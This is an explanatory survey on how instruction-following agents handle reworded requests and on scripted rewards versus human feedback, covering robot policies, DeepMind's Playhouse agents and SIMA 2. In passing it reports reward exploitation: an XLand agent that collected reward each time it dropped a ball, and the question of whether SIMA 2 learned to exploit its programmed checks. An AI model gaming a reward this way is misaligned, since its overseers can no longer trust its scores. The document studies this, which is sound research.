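Robot policies often fail when an instruction is reworded. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two policies, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 attempts when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's success on one task by 44 percentage points, even though π0 had already trained on varied phrasings. Chance doesn't explain the fall from 100% to 2%, but it may explain some of the smaller differences,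 because Watts and Cui searched hundreds of pairs of instructions without correcting for the number of comparisons.

They also collected 363 different phrasings from acquaintances aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do it. Success averaged 23.0% on these phrasings and 36.1% on the standard instructions, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 12 standard instructions.

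A wording gap is hard to distinguish from a goal gap using scores alone. With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that involved nouns absent from its robot training. When Watts and Cui searched for the best phrasing of every task, the difference shrank to 3 points. This suggests that much of the original difference came from trouble with the new objects' names rather than with the objects themselves. The search needed many scored attempts at each task, which a user with a new request wouldn't have.

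A policy can also seem robust to rewording because it ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models scoring over 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks, produced the same output when the instruction was corrupted or meaningless, because they had memorised movements and room layouts. In Watts and Cui's tests, convoluted phrasing cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks it had trained on, but made no measurable difference on other tasks, where success was already about 50%. A good test of wording must therefore also change the goal but keep the scene the same, and check that the behaviour changes.

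For this reason, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used ten tasks that share one scene. It found that information about the correct task survived the language part of the network, but the part that produces movements mishandled it. This agrees with the BabyAI result, where adding BERT to the agent didn't help but translating the sentence did. An encoder can represent "hot plate" and "stove" as near-synonyms, but training a policy on only one of them doesn't teach it to treat them alike.

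Typing errors are still a problem. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of Nvidia's GR00T policy succeeded 61% of the time with light typing errors and 42.5% with heavy ones. With paraphrases, it succeeded 61% to 62% of the time at every level. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two ways of testing language robustness gave conflicting results, so none of these percentages should be treated as a measure of a policy's general ability to understand people.

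The most practical repair resembles projection. Watts and Cui had a language model analyse which phrasings worked and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never changing it to "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each new instruction before the robot moved. This raised success on the human phrasings from 23% to roughly 28%. The rules were based on automatically checked simulated attempts and recorded expert movements, so nobody had to judge the robot's behaviour.

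Replacing the scripted check with a pretrained model would make the reward sensitive to wording too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave vision-language models recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of the robots' goals. Rewording the goal could change a model's verdict on the same recording from failure to success, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably prevented this.

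### One command in five wordings

Suppose an agent has trained on the template "Put a mug on the tray", and five people ask for this task in their own words. The results above suggest which method would help with each wording.

| What the person says or types | What differs from the template | Method most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| "Put a cup on the tray." | One noun | BERT |
| "Set the coffee mug on the serving platter." | The verb and both nouns | BERT with an extra trained layer and typing noise |
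| "Put a mig on the tray." | One letter | Word pieces and typing noise |
| "My mug belongs on the tray." | It is a statement, not a command | Projection or a rewriting model |
| "Put that one over there." | Pointing replaces both nouns | None that reads only text |

"Cup" is the easiest case, because BERT's representations of "cup" and "mug" are similar and the rest of the sentence is familiar. With "serving platter", the encoder has to combine words into a phrase, and success in Hill and colleagues' test with two new nouns was at most 70%. The misspelling "mig" is also a word for a fighter plane, so an encoder might place it far from "mug", but training with noisy spelling exposes an agent to such errors. Projection suits "My mug belongs on the tray" because it can only choose commands, and the nearest one is probably right.

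"Put that one over there" differs from the training instructions only in wording, since the agent has trained on the goal. But its meaning depends on where the speaker is pointing, and a text encoder doesn't receive that information. A generator could produce simulated speakers who point, but their gestures would need to resemble people's.

Suppose a sixth person says, "Put my mug on the tray, but quietly, the baby's asleep." Projection would map this to "Put a mug on the tray" and drop the rest. An encoder would keep "quietly" and represent it as similar to "softly", but that doesn't help an agent that has never practised being quiet. Pretraining can connect new words to behaviour the agent has learned, but it can't by itself supply missing behaviour or change what the check requires.

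Wang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much better wording could achieve. They asked crowd workers to make up any questions they liked for a calendar and received 181 usable ones. Their grammar could state 52% of them. The parser answered 46.3% of those correctly, compared with 74.4% on paraphrases of generated calendar questions. It can't produce a query outside its grammar, so in the coverage formula s_out is about 0, and

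S ≈ 0.52 × 0.463 ≈ 0.24.

Perfect handling of wording would raise this to at most 0.52. These were invented questions about a single subject, so the figures don't carry over to a household, but any system that can only choose among its designers' goals has such a ceiling. Another 20% of the questions failed because they used relative times, as in "What time is my next meeting?" One more kind of rule might have raised the ceiling to about 0.72. A careful designer could have thought of it in advance, but these designers discovered the omission by reading what people had asked.

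## Direct comparison: scripted rewards against human feedback, judged by people

In the wording experiments, programs usually decided whether an agent had succeeded, but DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team asked people to decide. In 2022, after two agents had learned to imitate human players, the team trained one with scripted rewards and the other with human judgements. Raters watched both agents attempt requests that other people had made. This is close to a direct test of scripted tasks against human feedback, but the agents differed in more than the source of their rewards.

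### Starting from imitation

The experiments took place in the Playhouse, the team's randomised simulated house. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, pairs of people played the setter and solver game there for five minutes at a time. They produced almost three years of recordings, with 778,808 different instructions. An agent, MIA ("multimodal interactive agent"), learned to imitate the solvers. When people then gave MIA requests in real time, it succeeded at more than 70% of them, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers.

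MIA reached that level without any reward, but it could not handle a new noun or verb until it had trained on human examples. When the researchers added a drum to the house, MIA reached its best performance at lifting the drum and naming its colour with less than 12 hours of recorded human play. It learned to "clear" a table or shelf from about one hour of demonstrations. Once an agent has a broad base of skills, people can therefore fill a particular gap with fairly little human data, provided somebody notices the gap.

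Imitation also copies people's mistakes, because behavioural cloning does not distinguish them from skilled play. The recordings behind *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* include misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention. To improve on imitation, the team needed judgements of how well the agent was doing.

### Five million marks

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team recorded people playing with each other and with an imitation agent. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent, took over its body when it was failing, and then handed control back.

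Raters marked moments of progress or regression in the recordings. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had a single rater. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours of footage.

Raters gave a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the instruction to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck deserved a positive mark, while wandering into another room or knocking over other objects deserved a negative one. Raters could therefore penalise damage not mentioned in the instruction.

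Researchers who train language models on human preferences usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Two episodes in different houses, with different conversations, are much harder to compare. The team's reward model therefore compares two moments in the same episode. It gives each moment t a score U(t), based on everything that has happened so far. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the training loss is

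- −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks between them are positive;
- −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all the marks between them are negative;
- C·(U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are no marks between them.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the constant C sets the weight of the unmarked pairs. The method skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The team calls this an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, after a standard statistical model of choices between two options.

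Suppose the setter asks the solver to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, and a rater gives a positive mark when the solver picks up the roll. The rater doesn't have to say how much better this moment is than the one before. If the model scores the moment before at 0 and the moment after at 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the moment after at −1, the loss is about 1.31, and training will push that score up.

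The reward at each step is the change in score:

r_t = U(t + 1) − U(t).

Over an episode, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. Discounting aside, an agent that keeps picking up an object and dropping it should gain almost nothing, because the score falls with every drop. XLand's fourth-generation agent, by contrast, collected reward each time it let go of the ball in Stop Rolling. A scripted reward could also be based on changes in a score, so this advantage doesn't depend on human judges.

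The reward model can also account for the order of events, because it processes all the images and dialogue up to the moment it scores. One of the team's test requests was to put a paper roll in the bathtub and then lift a bar of soap. XLand's grammar cannot express such a sequence, but this reward model could in principle learn to reward it.

The main weakness of the human feedback is that raters tend to mark progress they can see at once. The researchers warn that this could make an agent short-sighted, so that it avoids a step raters usually mark as a mistake even when the request can't be fulfilled without it.

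A program generated part of the reward model's training data. In about one in three episodes, chosen at random, it created an artificial failure by attaching an instruction from a different episode or replacing the solver's words with someone else's. These examples took no extra human time, but the program could make them only by scrambling the thousands of correct matches that people had already recorded.

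### Practice on replayed requests

An agent needs far more practice than people can supervise live, so the team restored the house from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored each attempt, so one recorded request could provide any number of attempts with no one watching. However, a replayed setter can't react to the agent, even to answer a question about which ball she means.

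The agent began as a copy of the imitation agent and went on imitating people during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked its progress with six scripted probe tasks, which are automatic tests with a template instruction and a hard-coded success check:

- Go: move to a named object.
- Lift: pick up a named object.
- Position: put one object next to another.
- Colour: give the colour of an object.
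- Count: give the number of objects of some kind.
- Exist: answer whether the room contains a particular thing.

On the Position task, imitation alone stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also improved on the other five tasks, although it had never received a scripted reward for any of them. Training transferred well in at least this direction, from human requests with a learned reward to scripted tests.

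In live play, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and reported whether it had succeeded, which it did 89% of the time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent was also faster than the imitation agent, and it improved more at moving and handling objects than at answering questions.

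The team then ran the whole loop twice for one kind of request, building a tower. People played 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, raters marked them, and the team trained a new agent. People then played another 66,000 episodes with that agent. The agent from the second round built towers better than the average human player. A second round of marking helped because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have already judged, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

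That is 121,000 episodes for one skill. A programmer could write a check for stacked objects in an afternoon. The check would need extra conditions for requests that named particular objects or places, but for towers it would probably still take less work than human feedback.

### The agent trained on scripts

For comparison, the team trained an agent on the six probe tasks with scripted rewards, and it did well on them. The team then tested it on 162 scenarios taken from recordings of people with agents. In each scenario, the agent takes over just after a person has made a request, and raters judge a video of what it does next. The scripted-reward agent scored poorly, whereas the agent trained on human feedback did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone. The researchers suggest that the scripted-reward agent could not generalise to the variety of requests.

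This explanation can be checked against the published list of requests. By a rough count, only 30 of the 162 requests belong to one of the six types the agent had practised, even ignoring differences in wording. Nearly 40 ask for rows, towers or shapes such as triangles. Many others involve handing something over, touching one object with another, or taking things out of a container. In the coverage formula, c was therefore below 0.2, so the agent depended on its earlier imitation for most of the test.

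Most of the missing types could also have been scripted. A program can easily check whether a box is empty, and it can test whether three red objects lie in a row once somebody has decided how straight the row must be. Some requests are difficult because of their wording. "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object" seems to mean a hairdryer and a chair, and the goal is an ordinary Position task. A pretrained language model would probably help more with that wording than extra scripts or marks would. A few requests, such as asking what the agent is noticing right now, have too many good answers for a simple check.

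The failure therefore seems to be due mainly to the narrow scripts. Six task types are far from massive diversity, even if a generator can fill each template with many objects. An agent trained on six hundred types might also have failed, but this experiment did not test that.

The two agents also differed in more than one way. One practised template requests with scripted rewards, and the other practised human requests with a reward model trained on human judgements. Either the human requests or the human judgements may have helped more. The table lists the combinations the team tested.

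| Requests used for practice | Scripted reward | Reward model trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for six task types | Good on the six probes, poor on the 162 scenarios | No result |
| Replayed human requests | No result | 89% success in live play |
| Requests from a trained setter agent | No result | As good in live play, worse on the 162 scenarios |

The last row comes from a smaller experiment, in which the team trained a second agent to imitate human setters, so that it could look around a new house and make its own requests. A solver that practised on these generated requests did as well as one that practised on replayed human requests, both in live play and on an older set of easier scenarios, but it did worse on the harder ones. In this game, a generator that has learned from people what to ask can therefore replace recorded requests for much of what people ordinarily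 asked, but it is less useful for preparing a solver for unusual or difficult requests.

The 162 scenarios were hard by design, because they came from episodes in which the team had told setters to make requests the agent would struggle with. Both agents faced the same scenarios, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but success on them is a poor estimate of success on everyday requests. The 89% figure comes from live play, for which the scripted-reward agent has no corresponding result, so it shouldn't be compared with that agent's score on the scenarios.

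The feedback-trained agent also had the advantage of familiar requests. The team collected that agent's training requests with the same general prompts, such as "Ask the other player to lift something," that it used for other games between people and agents. The scripted-reward agent had to move to a different distribution of requests, and domain adaptation theory would predict a loss from that alone.

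Finally, both agents first learned by imitating years of human play, and the experiment compared two ways of improving them from there. Even if scripted rewards had won, that would not have shown that generated tasks can replace human data. The team started with imitation because, they argued, people can teach an incompetent agent very little by judging it. That argument doesn't apply to scripted rewards, which take so little effort to compute that an agent can keep trying until it happens to succeed. The XLand agents, for example, learned without human demonstrations.

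### How well scripted probes track human judgement

If scripted test scores closely matched people's judgments of which agents are good, a developer could use the tests instead of people for much of the work. The Interactive Agents Team viewed this idea less favourably over time.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, which introduced the six probes, concluded that scripted tests and human evaluation generally rank agents in the same order. Raters who watched videos judged that the simplest imitation agent succeeded 20% of the time. Successive additions to the training method raised this to 37%, 47% and 57%, and the probe scores rose too. In live play the best agent scored 59%. But these agents differed so much in quality that almost any sensible test would have ranked them roughly correctly. The team had also used the probes to decide which training runs to keep and when to stop them.

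In the same study, people who played the six probes did well but not perfectly, even though the tasks were as simple as picking something up. The researchers concluded that players' ideas of when a task was finished did not always match the programmed definitions.

They had similar trouble with MIA a year later. A check for the Colour task has to anticipate answers such as "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue", and a check for Lift needs a height, which can hardly be the same for a mug and a table. When the researchers later corrected their check for Count, scores changed by up to 30%, although the agent had not changed. They warned that such errors would do more harm in a reward than in a test, because the agent would learn from them.

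*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) measured the agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers compared three cheaper measures with success in live play:

| Measure | Correlation with live human evaluation |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
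| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 |
| Replayed scenarios judged by people | 0.81 |

The published p-values are consistent with a sample of about 20 agents. With so few, the true correlation for the probes could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.85, so the order of the last two rows is less certain than it looks. The probes were clearly better than nothing, but they were most useful for spotting bad agents and became too noisy to trust once agents were fairly competent.

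The agents in this comparison were also variants of MIA, which had never received the probes' rewards. Training directly on the probes can break the link between probe scores and general ability, as seems to have happened with the scripted-reward agent. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* anticipated this problem. A designer could build an agent that handles objects perfectly but can't speak, and it would top the ranking on a handling task while being of little use to most of the people who talked to it. A test of six abilities can represent many abilities only if nobody trains on those six in particular. A much larger set of scripts would be harder to exploit this way, which is an argument for diversity.

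Learned judges can have the same weakness. The 2020 study trained a network on people's verdicts and used it to estimate success rates for many agents. Its estimates tracked the human ones closely, with an R² of 0.923. But its balanced accuracy on individual episodes by the best agent was only 62%. Guessing would give 50%, and a second human rater got about 90% on a mix of human and agent episodes. Errors that cancel out in an average can still mislead an agent that receives each verdict as a reward. A high correlation with human judgement is therefore weak evidence that a test would make a good reward, whether the test is scripted or learned.

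Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. The replayed scenarios in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* came from an earlier set of 160, and average human players succeeded on only about 73% of them, although experts could get close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59, the player was at fault, often through clumsiness or not trying. The other 41 were due to the rater. Of these, 11 were mistakes, 15 involved an ambiguous answer, and 15 came from very strict judging, such as rejecting a row of potted plants because some were lying on their sides. Claims that an agent has overtaken "human performance" on such a test refer to the average player's rather low success rate.

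Live evaluation is also biased because people give somewhat easier instructions to agents that seem less competent. The request distribution p(x) therefore depends partly on the agent's ability, a(x), and live success rates overstate how capable weak agents are. If anything, the gap between imitation and human feedback in live play was larger than it appeared. Replayed scenarios avoid this problem because every agent gets the same requests, but they leave out any conversation after the agent takes over.

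### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 also used human judges, who compared videos of the entrants' Minecraft agents. The organisers chose tasks for which a reward function would be hard to write. Entrants had to train agents to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of a village. The organisers provided a short written description of each task, which defined it, along with human demonstrations.

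The winning team in 2021 combined human data with a good deal of programming. Its agent learned to navigate from demonstrations and to recognise useful landscape features from human labels, while a hand-written program divided each task into stages and decided when to move to the next. So it can be easy to program how to do a task even when it is hard to program what counts as a good result. For instance, to take a scenic picture of a waterfall, the agent has to move some distance away and turn round, which is simple to program, but judging whether the picture is scenic is not. In 2022, human players still did much better than the best entries.

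BASALT shows that people can set and judge tasks that lack a ready-made check. It wasn't designed to test whether practice on thousands of other, scripted tasks would have helped, and its four tasks are too few to show much about how common such tasks are.

### The missing experiment

The Playhouse has nearly everything needed to test the scaling claim by training a series of agents, each on more types of scripted task than the last, and then giving them all the same human requests.

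A natural first step would be to go from six task types to about 25. The team's setters worked from 25 general prompts, 15 for instructions and 10 for questions, and the six probes match only six of them. The missing prompts include handing something over, putting one thing underneath another, describing where something is and comparing two sizes. A few, such as "perform an activity of your choice", have no single script. A generator could then combine relations, objects and sequences to reach hundreds or thousands of types. Each set of types should include the previous one, so that a drop in performance can't be due to losing a useful task. Filling the same six templates with more objects would be a separate experiment, because it adds instances without adding types.

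All the agents would need task instructions with equally varied wording, written by the same language model if the researchers use one. Otherwise an agent trained on more task types might do better simply because it had seen more words.

The test should use both ordinary and challenging requests, and raters shouldn't know which agent they are watching. It would also need more than 162 requests. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error from 162 requests can be as high as four percentage points, however often the agent repeats each one, because repetition adds no new requests. Giving every agent the same requests would make comparisons more precise, but measuring gains of two or three points would probably still take at least a thousand.

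Two further comparisons would separate the ingredients that the 2022 experiment mixed together:

- An agent could practise replayed human requests with scripted rewards. Writing a check for each request by hand would take too long, but a language model could draft the code. Researchers could run the drafts on episodes that raters had already marked and see how often code and people disagree.
- An agent could practise generated requests with the reward model trained on human marks. If it did nearly as well as the agent that practised human requests, the judgements would matter more than the requests.

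Running the series twice, with and without initial imitation, would show how much the result depends on demonstrations. An agent trained without any human play would be the real test of replacement. If it learned from scripts to move, carry and answer, but people still rated it well below the agents that had demonstrations, the gap would measure what demonstrations contribute.

There is some reason to expect success on human requests to rise, at least initially, as diversity grows. In the 2020 study, researchers trained one agent only on recordings in which the setter had said "put", "position" or "place". A second agent, trained on an eighth of those recordings plus all the recordings of other requests, was better at positioning objects, so the variety helped more than extra practice at the skill itself. But the recordings were human demonstrations, and the test was a scripted probe.

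Other studies each did part of the experiment. The Adaptive Agent study and *DIVE* both varied the diversity of generated tasks but did not have people judge the results. The Playhouse comparison used human judges but tested only one level of diversity in its scripted tasks.

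## Agents trained across many video games: SIMA and SIMA 2

The Playhouse agents learned and worked in one kind of simulated house. Google DeepMind then extended the approach to many video games in SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). SIMA trains agents in a much wider variety of worlds, but people still supply instructions and demonstrations, so it doesn't test scripted goals alone. It does provide evidence on whether practice in many worlds helps an agent in a new one, and on which requests a program can check in worlds that researchers didn't build.

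### Learning from players

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the first SIMA agent. The researchers used four research simulators, including the Playhouse, and seven commercial games, in which players fly between planets, build factories or wreck things as a goat. The agent received only the screen image and an instruction in ordinary English, and it acted through the keyboard and mouse, as a player would.

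These games are poorly suited to trial-and-error learning on the scale of XLand. They run in real time, and each running copy needs its own graphics processor, so the team couldn't run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. The games also don't provide a reward for following arbitrary instructions. The team therefore relied on behavioural cloning from human play. Some participants played freely, and annotators added instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others played the setter and solver game from the Playhouse.

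The agent mainly learned to follow instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, such as "go to your ship". For a longer task, the user has to do the planning by dividing it into steps.

Imitation can also teach an agent to do whatever players usually do in a given place and ignore the words. To counteract this, Abi Raad and colleagues had the agent compute its preferences among actions twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

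π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ·(π(image, language) − π(image, no language)).

Suppose the instruction "open the menu" raises the score for the menu key from 0.5 to 2. With λ = 1, the final score is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the agent becomes more likely to press that key. The agent did noticeably worse without this adjustment in the three research simulators where the team tested it.

### Checking success in somebody else's game

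To check whether an agent succeeded, researchers need to know what happened, but they usually can't read a commercial game's internal state. Abi Raad and colleagues used three sources of information, depending on the environment.

In the research simulators, a program can read the game state directly, so it can check a task such as "lift the green cube" much as XLand's program checks its goals. In many of these tests, an attempt counted as a failure if the agent touched the wrong object first, even if it would later have lifted the right one.

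In No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, and Valheim, a Viking survival game, a program checks whether the agent has completed a task by reading the text on the screen. Both games display messages when a player collects a resource or opens certain menus, so the program can check tasks such as "collect wood" or "open the exosuit menu". The games' designers chose which events to display, presumably because players want to know about them, so these tasks are probably closer to players' concerns than XLand's goals, which are relations between objects such as spheres and floors. But the program can't use these messages to check anything the designers didn't think worth displaying, and many games show far less text.

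For other instructions, the team asked people who had played the game for at least 16 hours to rate videos of the agent, typically with five judges per video. The team told the judges to fail the agent if it did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

Abi Raad and colleagues give "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" as an example of an instruction that may match no goal state in the game. A game might store the position of every rock but have no variable for a pile, because nothing in the game depends on one. With full access to the game's state, a researcher could write a check for at least four rocks within half a metre of one another. But four flat stones under a bush would pass, even though they don't mark the spot, because somebody coming back wouldn't notice them.

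Their other example, "see if you can jump over this chasm", raises a different problem. An agent that genuinely tries and falls in has arguably done what the person asked, since she now knows the answer. A program that checked whether the agent had reached the far side would therefore use the wrong test, even if it tracked the agent's position perfectly.

The complete test set had 1,485 tasks across seven environments. The team based the human-judged tasks on a list of common English verbs and added verbs that came up during play. These tasks range from "turn left" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay". This is a sensible way to cover the language broadly, but the average score doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed on the requests people would actually make.

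### One game or many

To find out whether the variety of games helped, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a specialist agent for each of the seven test environments. The general agent did better than the specialist in all seven, by 67% on average. This is a relative figure, so a 67% improvement on a 30% success rate would be a success rate of about 50%. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.036).

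The specialists had the same pretrained vision models as the general agent, so the benefit must have come mainly from learning to act in several games. However, the general agent also learned from many more recordings in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of games and how much from the extra data. It also doesn't show how the benefit grows with the number of games.

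Other agents trained on every environment except one and then attempted tasks in the one left out. They almost always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. They were good at skills that many games share, such as walking down a hill or using the left mouse button to grab things. The specialists were better at interactions specific to their own game, so two agents with similar averages could have quite different abilities.

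Some of the left-out environments weren't entirely new, because the team had tuned the vision models on images from them. Goat Simulator 3 is a clean test of transfer because the team used none of its images for this tuning, and the agent trained without the game still did about as well as the specialist. But the team had relatively little Goat Simulator 3 data, so the specialist was easier to match. Transfer to WorldLab was especially strong, partly because it shares an engine with the other research simulators and many of its tests involve general skills such as recognising colours.

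On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, experienced players succeeded 60% of the time and SIMA 34%. An agent given no instructions succeeded 11% of the time by doing things that players often do. The human score was low partly because the judging was strict. For example, a player could fail for opening the starship menu before recharging a mining beam. Many people who asked for a recharged beam wouldn't mind the detour, so the human judges may not have applied the same standard as someone who wanted the task done.

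### What went into SIMA 2

Google DeepMind announced SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, on 13 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The technical report, *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family. SIMA 2 still sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, but it now writes its key presses and mouse movements as text. It can also converse and reason in words before acting.

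People supplied most of the data for its game training, and they had some part in nearly every stage.

| Ingredient | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| General language, vision and knowledge | Gemini's pretraining on internet-scale data, some of which the team mixed into the game training |
| Recordings of free play | Players, who described their own actions afterwards |
| Setter and solver recordings | Pairs of people, one giving live instructions and the other playing |
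| Recordings of set tasks, such as "Craft a stone axe" | Players, starting from a saved point in the game |
| Extra descriptions and reasoning for the recordings | Gemini models |
| "Bridge" data, which links conversation and reasoning to actions | Gemini Pro, writing dialogue and reasoning for a small set of successful examples |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Mostly participants, who suggested things to do nearby |
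| Questions about screenshots | People, who also wrote the answers |
| Rewards | Programs that checked the task or the answer |

An agent learns slightly different things from the two main kinds of recording. In free play, the description comes after the action, so it records what the player did, which may not be what anyone would have asked for. In the setter and solver game, the request prompts the action. Bolton and colleagues make this distinction, and it matters for coverage because only the setter and solver recordings contain requests.

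For reinforcement learning, the team put participants at random points in the games and asked them to explore and suggest several tasks they could complete from there. Each training task consisted of a saved game, a written instruction and a scripted success check. To find more tasks, the team ran these checks on all the human recordings. When a check found a moment where a player had reached a goal, the team paired that moment with a saved game from shortly before or after it. The team removed any task that a person couldn't complete within the time limit.

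This is a large-scale use of human requests with scripted rewards, a combination the Playhouse experiments did not test. Its main drawback is that a participant's suggestion, such as making a pile of rocks, could become a training task only if somebody could write a check for it. Participants were also asked what was possible nearby, which may differ from what they would ask a companion to do during a game. The tasks therefore came from people, but both the procedure and the filters separate them from the distribution of requests players would make.

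### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

Bolton and colleagues first made the tests harder. In many tasks the on-screen message now had to stay visible for several seconds, so that an agent couldn't pass by accidentally opening a menu and closing it. Some tasks also limited what the agent could do after succeeding, to test whether it knew it had finished. Others gave several instructions in a row and required success at every one. The first SIMA agent scores lower on these tests than on the 2024 ones, so results from the two reports aren't comparable.

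On the new tests, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in the environments used for training. The improvement was similar whether people or programs judged the attempts. This is some evidence that SIMA 2 didn't mainly learn to exploit the programmed checks that reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing, which should have raised its automatic scores much more than its scores with human judges. However, the agreement is only between averages, and the tasks judged by people weren't the same as the automatic ones.

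SIMA 2 came close to experienced players at interacting with things and handling objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires creeping up from downwind and then attacking quickly. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better when the team removed the limits.

All of this concerns new tasks in games the agent had practised. A recent survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), points out that success on held-out levels of a familiar game doesn't establish transfer to another game, where the same action may have a different effect. Bolton and colleagues tested for this transfer by measuring SIMA 2's success in two games they had kept out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, they used 50 types of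 task from the MineDojo benchmark, with 15 starting points each. They also guided the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, but didn't measure a success rate there.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types, whereas SIMA completed tasks from only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. A type seems to count if the agent completed it at least once, so 26 out of 50 shouldn't be read as a 52% success rate.

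The researchers also recruited people who had played video games but never ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players completed roughly 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the ability of a person playing these games for the first time, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a direct comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly.

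The comparison also rests on only 16 Minecraft tasks and 25 ASKA tasks, so a single Minecraft task accounts for about six percentage points. People learned the rules of a new game within two or three tasks, which is why the researchers counted only first attempts. Over a longer series of tasks, a human beginner would soon do better than SIMA 2. SIMA 2 also wasn't a complete beginner at Minecraft, because Gemini's pretraining had taught it a good deal about what things in the game look like and are called. ASKA has been available only since June 2024, so it's the better test of an unfamiliar game.

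### What Gemini contributed and what the game training contributed

The improvement in understanding language is the easiest to explain. The first SIMA agent learned all its language from the annotated recordings, so it was limited to their vocabulary. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game training was entirely in English. When told to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that it should look for a red house. These are selected examples without success rates, but the ability very likely came from Gemini. The examples extend the earlier results with BERT, in which a pretrained encoder connected new words to behaviour the agent had already learned.

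Gemini rarely succeeded in these games without the extra training. Bolton and colleagues gave ordinary Gemini models the automatic tests from the ten training environments and worked hard to find good prompts. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

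The difference between 3.2% and SIMA 2's score is the combined effect of human recordings, Gemini-written dialogue and reinforcement learning. Bolton and colleagues give separate scores for the agent before and after reinforcement learning only on programming, mathematics and science questions. They don't report how much the scripted rewards improved its ability to follow instructions in games. That is probably the most important number missing from the report for judging whether scripted tasks can replace human feedback.

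The benefit of training on many games is just as hard to isolate. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA in its underlying model, its recordings, its reinforcement learning and slightly in its choice of games, so the doubled success rate can't be attributed to any one of them. A version of SIMA 2 trained on a single game would show what variety adds once an agent has Gemini's knowledge. Variety might add less than the 67% found in 2024, because pretraining already covers some of what games have in common. It might also add more, if Gemini helps the agent recognise that two games require the same skill.

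A more direct test of replacement would start from Gemini, leave out all recordings of human play, and train only on tasks with automatic checks. Successes would be rare at first. At a rate of 3.2%, Flash-Lite would succeed about once in 31 attempts. If each attempt took ten seconds, one running copy of a game would produce a success about every five minutes, which is slow but not hopeless. But despite this average, there are probably many tasks at which the model never succeeds. A scripted reward alone would teach it nothing about those, so demonstrations may be most valuable there.

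Such an experiment would still use tasks that people had suggested. Bolton and colleagues went further in ASKA, where SIMA 2 improved by practising tasks that another Gemini model set and scored, but SIMA 2 had already learned to play from people.

### Other game agents up to October 2026

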